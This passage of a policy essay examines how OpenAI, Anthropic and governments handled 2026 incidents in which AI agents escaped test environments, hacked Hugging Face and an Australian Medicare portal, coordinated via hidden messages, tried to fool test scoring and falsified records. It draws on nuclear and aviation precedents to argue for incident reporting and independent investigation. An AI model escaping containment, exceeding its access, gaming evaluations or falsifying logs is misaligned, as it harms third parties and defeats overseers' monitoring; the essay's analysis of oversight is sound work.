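A first case can also teach more than a later one. Grace writes that "one data point may be valuable when we have few", and a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows why. If you know nothing about how often something works, and it has worked s times in n tries, the rule puts its chance of working next time at

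(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no tries, the estimated chance of success is 50 percent. One success raises it to 67 percent. After 50 successes in 100 tries, one more raises it by only half a percentage point. The rule assumes that nobody picked the case because it succeeded, so Asilomar should raise the estimate by less than the rule gives.

The 1991 paper *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, describes how organisations learn more from rare events. Organisations study one event in great detail, from several points of view, and treat near misses as evidence about what could have happened. Khong could learn something from one war because a single crisis can contain hundreds of decisions, and letters and minutes often show why people made them.

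Comparing carefully chosen pairs of accidents also helps. The accidents at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island began in the same way and differed mainly in how much power the reactor was producing. Three Mile Island changed the whole industry, while Davis-Besse changed very little. One pair doesn't prove that governments and companies ignore near misses, but it is better evidence than any comparison between a reactor and a virus.

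Researchers can also test a lesson by leaving out its most famous example. The claim that governments agree quickly after a disaster relies heavily on Chernobyl. It is better supported that governments resist giving inspectors real power, because this also fits the Biological Weapons Convention and the rules on disease outbreaks.

Better records would make future comparisons less dependent on famous incidents. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it now receives around 100,000 a year. One of the works in Hatz's review recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they will report, before they know which ones will be embarrassing.

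## How governments and companies handled the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.) OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, in an environment that should have had no internet access. A week after the break-in ended, OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible.

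Over the next three months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more incidents. The known damage was limited, so these were warning shots rather than disasters. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an OpenAI employee who hoped the company would use "the rare gift of a warning shot" to do better.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI set out what it knew and when:

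| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices around the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service, and switch it off |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
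| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alarm goes off, and OpenAI starts stopping the tests within six hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

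OpenAI concedes that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone stress the sighting in late May, more than six weeks before the attack.

On 27 June the responders worked out that agents were leaving each other messages on a shared service. More than a week later, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the messages or see why they mattered. Similarly, before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer's warning about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse got lost inside Babcock & Wilcox without reaching anyone with the authority to act.

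Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an "autonomous AI agent system". The connection to OpenAI emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could change the credentials, and learned that it had already changed two after the attack. The Decoder, citing Reuters and a Hugging Face co-founder, reports that the companies didn't communicate until about 20 July. That conflicts with OpenAI's account of its message on 17 July, unless the message went to ordinary customer support.

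Hugging Face had brought in the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind the attack. A law requiring OpenAI to report its agents' attacks would have had no effect until 20 July, when OpenAI found out. By that day the OECD, a group of mostly richer countries, had already listed the attack in its public incident monitor. The entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), could only repeat what Hugging Face had disclosed.

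### How long it took to tell the victims

On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The two cases can be set beside the deadlines for disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents:

| | Time to recognise the event | Time to tell others |
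|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Less than a day |
| Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days |
| Disease outbreak, by rule | 48 hours to assess it | 24 hours |
| American nuclear plant, by rule | 15 minutes to declare an emergency once operators can see the signs | 15 minutes for local authorities, an hour for the regulator |

The ranges for the Medicare portal depend on when in August OpenAI found out. Even if it found out on 31 August, the disease rules would have required a report by 3 September.

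In the Hugging Face case, nearly all the delay was in noticing the incident, and better monitoring would have shortened it. In the Australian case, OpenAI also waited at least ten days after it knew, which a legal deadline could have prevented. OpenAI has a partial excuse, because after July it reviewed a huge amount of past activity by its agents, and sorting serious cases from trivial ones takes time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Even so, a government health portal should have been among the first cases it dealt with.

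Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The earliest incidents were in April, at least 13 weeks before the disclosure. OpenAI had made its own disclosure nine days before Anthropic, which suggests that it prompted Anthropic's, though Anthropic may have been about to disclose the incidents anyway. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that Meta has also reported a smaller incident.

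Moscow admitted the Chernobyl accident within three days because Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Australia had no comparable warning, even though the agents had entered an Australian government system, and it had to wait for OpenAI to disclose the incident.

### Investigators on the company's terms

OpenAI led the investigation of its own incident. OpenAI (2026) said that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were checking its findings and that a safety committee of its board was overseeing the review. The company also let in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

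METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back when they reported gaps in the data. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

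OpenAI chose the dates and the questions, and it could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from cases marked in the text.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the review period as 7 to 13 July. METR says it was allowed to read records from 26 June onward, but almost all those it read were from 7 July or later. It was not allowed to examine OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for preventing a repeat. As a result, no outsider has published an examination of why staff let the test continue on 27 June, the decision a government would most want to understand.

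Even with these limits, the outside report was useful. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring. The two reports came out on the same day, and anyone who read only OpenAI's wouldn't have known that the motive was in doubt.

METR's conclusions also have weaknesses. The records were so long that the researchers had to use AI systems to read most of them. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that these systems were "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. METR also depends on good relations with AI companies. It admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting choices, but it stands by its findings.

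Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, also had to ask for information. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that on 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called on OpenAI to publish the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

### Who could order a halt

Before the attack, whoever was on call decided whether a test should continue, and on 27 June they let it go on. OpenAI acted much faster once it was worried. On 19 July its staff began shutting down the hacking tests about five and a half hours after the alarm. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model at the centre of the attack and of models derived from it. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family.

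OpenAI now plans to write down which kinds of behaviour staff must report to senior people, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify victims or approve a restart. Alexander raised a similar issue in 1976 when he asked what evidence would change the plan. The 26 August report describes the categories but not the thresholds, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the warning of 27 June would have crossed one.

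Several wider pauses followed. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training and halted outside hacking tests. In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models altogether.

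The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, which puts the start of the pause at 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the new flaws they found. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

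OpenAI designed this test, judged the result and announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood had published weaknesses they found in a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes. After American regulators closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in 1987, they made it wait for their approval to restart, but no outside body could make OpenAI do the same.

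### Washington's response

On 29 September, only ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The voluntary accord commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that it doesn't require companies to report incidents to a regulator and sets no deadlines.

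The closest precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors had the backing of insurers and a federal regulator. Outside auditors could do some of the same work under the accord, but no regulator backs them. The voluntary scheme for investment banks that ended in 2008 shows that such promises can have little effect without a regulator's backing.

A new government group, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways for companies to report break-ins and other AI incidents. According to Lee and Hedlin, the group isn't a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations binding. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has nearly $90 million, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

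Two bills that could change this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, had stalled in Congress when Lee and Hedlin wrote in October. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told The Indian Express that he couldn't say for sure whether the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, because companies don't have to report such incidents.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have caused it. The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents, which METR couldn't do. But because the FTC is investigating whether companies broke the law, they have a reason to volunteer as little as possible.

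The Australian inquiry has a different problem. The portal's records may show what the agents looked at, but OpenAI, a California company, owns the evidence of why they went there and when the company found out.

### Reporting duties already in law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, turns that into numbers of days. California and New York have laws of their own:

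| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| What companies must report | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury caused by stolen models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Largely the same as in California |
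| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

California's law might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nobody died or was injured, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law also counts deception, but only if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. METR found that some agents had tried to falsify the records of what they were doing. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, so lawyers could argue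 either way about whether this deception counts.

The European definition fits better because it includes cybersecurity breaches. A five-day deadline starting on 20 July would have expired on 25 July, and OpenAI had made the incident public by then. But the AI Act applies to models that companies put on the European market. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents that did most of the hacking ran on a research model that was only used internally. California tries to cover internal models by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using such models.

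None of these laws would have ensured that Australia heard about its portal. They require reports to go to officials in Brussels, Sacramento or New York, who have no general duty to pass them on to another country. Ordinary data-breach laws leave the same gap, since they usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and it may not know that one has happened. For nuclear accidents, a 1986 treaty requires governments to notify any country that may be affected. An AI law could easily include a similar clause, requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their agents enter without permission.

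All three deadlines also begin only when the company learns of an incident or decides that one has happened, so a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report. The American nuclear rules adopted after Three Mile Island had a similar gap, but since 2012 plants have also had to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the signs reaching their operators. AI rules could start the deadline at the first internal alarm about unauthorised access and let companies withdraw mistaken reports. That would have meant a report on the Hugging Face attack in late May or late June.

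### The channel to Beijing

On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a wider dialogue was to meet by November.

The channel has probably never carried a message about an incident, because it was still being planned in November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a plan on 10 November. Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that day that the two governments still had to settle the details. This isn't slow compared with the hotline between Washington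 and Moscow, which opened about eight months after a separate American proposal.

In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what the agreement means by an "incident" and who will answer at each end. An incident could be a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in the same article, worries about agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in the other country. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such a break-in isn't a deliberate attack, a problem that also troubled players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

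The Moscow hotline worked because it was cheap and each leader could usually find out what his own forces were doing. The AI channel would be just as cheap, but the US government can't usually find out what American companies' AI agents are doing. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company on 11 July and Beijing had called the next day, neither the White House nor OpenAI would have had an answer. Lee and Hedlin conclude that the two countries first need to make their own companies supply the information. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides responsibility for AI among several agencies, so it isn't obvious who would know.

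A channel between Washington and Beijing could still be useful before that happens. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking, and the Cold War record supports this. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers worked well for routine notices of missile tests, though each side could check those notices by watching the launch. A Chinese official could not check an American notice about a failed AI safety test this way unless the system had also done something in China.

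AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi also agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This promise is broader than the understanding President Biden reached with Xi in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also very hard to verify, because a commander who approves whatever a machine recommends would still technically be involved.

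A trade dispute could interrupt all of this. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes new American limits on China's access to AI technology and Chinese threats of countermeasures. If the channel is in daily use before the next dispute, it has a better chance of surviving than the first plan to visit Sverdlovsk had.

### A scale, an investigator and an emergency power

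OpenAI's plan to sort incidents by severity is for its own staff. A public scale would let everyone judge how serious an AI incident is, as the International Nuclear Event Scale does for reactor incidents. The nuclear scale works because engineers can measure a radioactive release and because governments agreed beforehand what each level meant. No single quantity describes how serious an AI incident is, but governments and companies could still agree now on what each level would mean.

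The nuclear scale's practice of rating harm and failed safeguards separately, then using the worse rating, would carry over well to AI incidents. The Hugging Face attack did modest harm, since the agents took some internal data and four private collections of code. But the failure of safeguards was serious, because the agents escaped their test environment, worked together for days without permission and attacked another company without their developer noticing. A scale based only on damage would have rated the attack too low. The company responsible also shouldn't set the rating, given that Japan's regulator took a month to rate Fukushima correctly and had more distance from the accident than a developer would.

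The usual model for an independent investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates plane crashes. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of METR's report posted on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted companies to give outsiders the access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has, or the law to require this after sufficiently severe incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track all such incidents and let outside experts lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and study their training data. METR has already documented 44 cases of agents defying their users, escaping tests or faking results.

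The NTSB's success depends on its legal right to the wreckage and records, and on publishing its findings without the airline's permission. Manufacturers help because they know the aircraft, but they don't control the conclusions. No AI investigator has those rights today, though a legislature could grant them.

A second, harder condition is that investigators have records the agents can't reach. Unlike a flight recorder, an AI agent can produce misleading records, and METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records it evaluated. Companies would have to start keeping secure records before an incident. The 44 documented cases should provide enough work for a small agency.

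The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. The best precedent is the order that closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. The regulator had clear legal authority, inspectors had already found the problems, and the plant was a single large facility that nobody could copy.

A few companies run most of the largest models in data centres, so the government would know whom to contact. But it would rely on those companies to report that something was wrong, and it would need a list of where the dangerous model was running. OpenAI missed a version of its own model when it ordered a full stop, and a model whose files are public can't be switched off.

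Speed is also a problem. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face within 13 hours. A cabinet that took a day to discuss the question would have been too late to prevent most of the break-in. An emergency power would be more useful for keeping a system off until someone independent has checked it, as happened at Peach Bottom. It would also disrupt less if used on a research model, which has no customers, than on a product that hospitals and banks have built into their work.

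### The case against binding rules and a slowdown

President Trump is the most powerful opponent of binding international rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit he opposed any global regulation that could hold AI back. According to Veja, he considers AI almost entirely positive but said it had some negative aspects that needed great care. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk to China, but that an arms control treaty for AI is still very unlikely.

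Most AI companies have also lobbied against regulation at home. They can fairly say that a rule written in 2026 may not fit the systems of 2028. California's list of incidents already fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, less than a year after the law took effect. That is a reason to let an agency update the definitions, which legislators could do while keeping the duty to report.

A stronger objection to compulsory reporting is that it could make companies less candid. OpenAI chose to let METR in and to share more data than it had first offered, but a company that feared fines might have had its lawyers respond instead. The American nuclear industry keeps its plant grades secret for a similar reason, and NASA promises confidentiality to pilots who report mistakes. Nuclear operators and airlines must also report serious accidents, yet people in both industries are still candid about small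 mistakes. AI law could likewise require companies to report break-ins and let them report failed tests confidentially.

Publishing too early can also help attackers. While testing its defences in the autumn, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a program that much of the web uses to compress data, and criminals could have exploited it before a fix was available. Prompt, private reports to the affected organisation and one government office would avoid most of this danger, and the details could be published later. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law.

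OpenAI has already notified more than 100 organisations without being legally required to, so it is hard to argue that notification is too burdensome. The Australian government's wait until 10 September is good evidence that a law is still needed, although a supporter of voluntary rules could cite OpenAI's notifications as a reason not to have one. OpenAI is also under intense public scrutiny, and a less famous developer could more easily have said nothing.

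The argument against a slowdown is stronger. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, and if they are less careful, the pause could leave everyone worse off. A country that paused alone would have the same problem. OpenAI's September pause doesn't test this argument, because 11 days is too short to set a leading developer back much. A pause of several months would require competitors to stop as well, and some way to check that they had. Inspectors have decades of practice counting missiles and measuring plutonium, but nobody has yet shown that they can check whether a rival's data centre is training an AI model.
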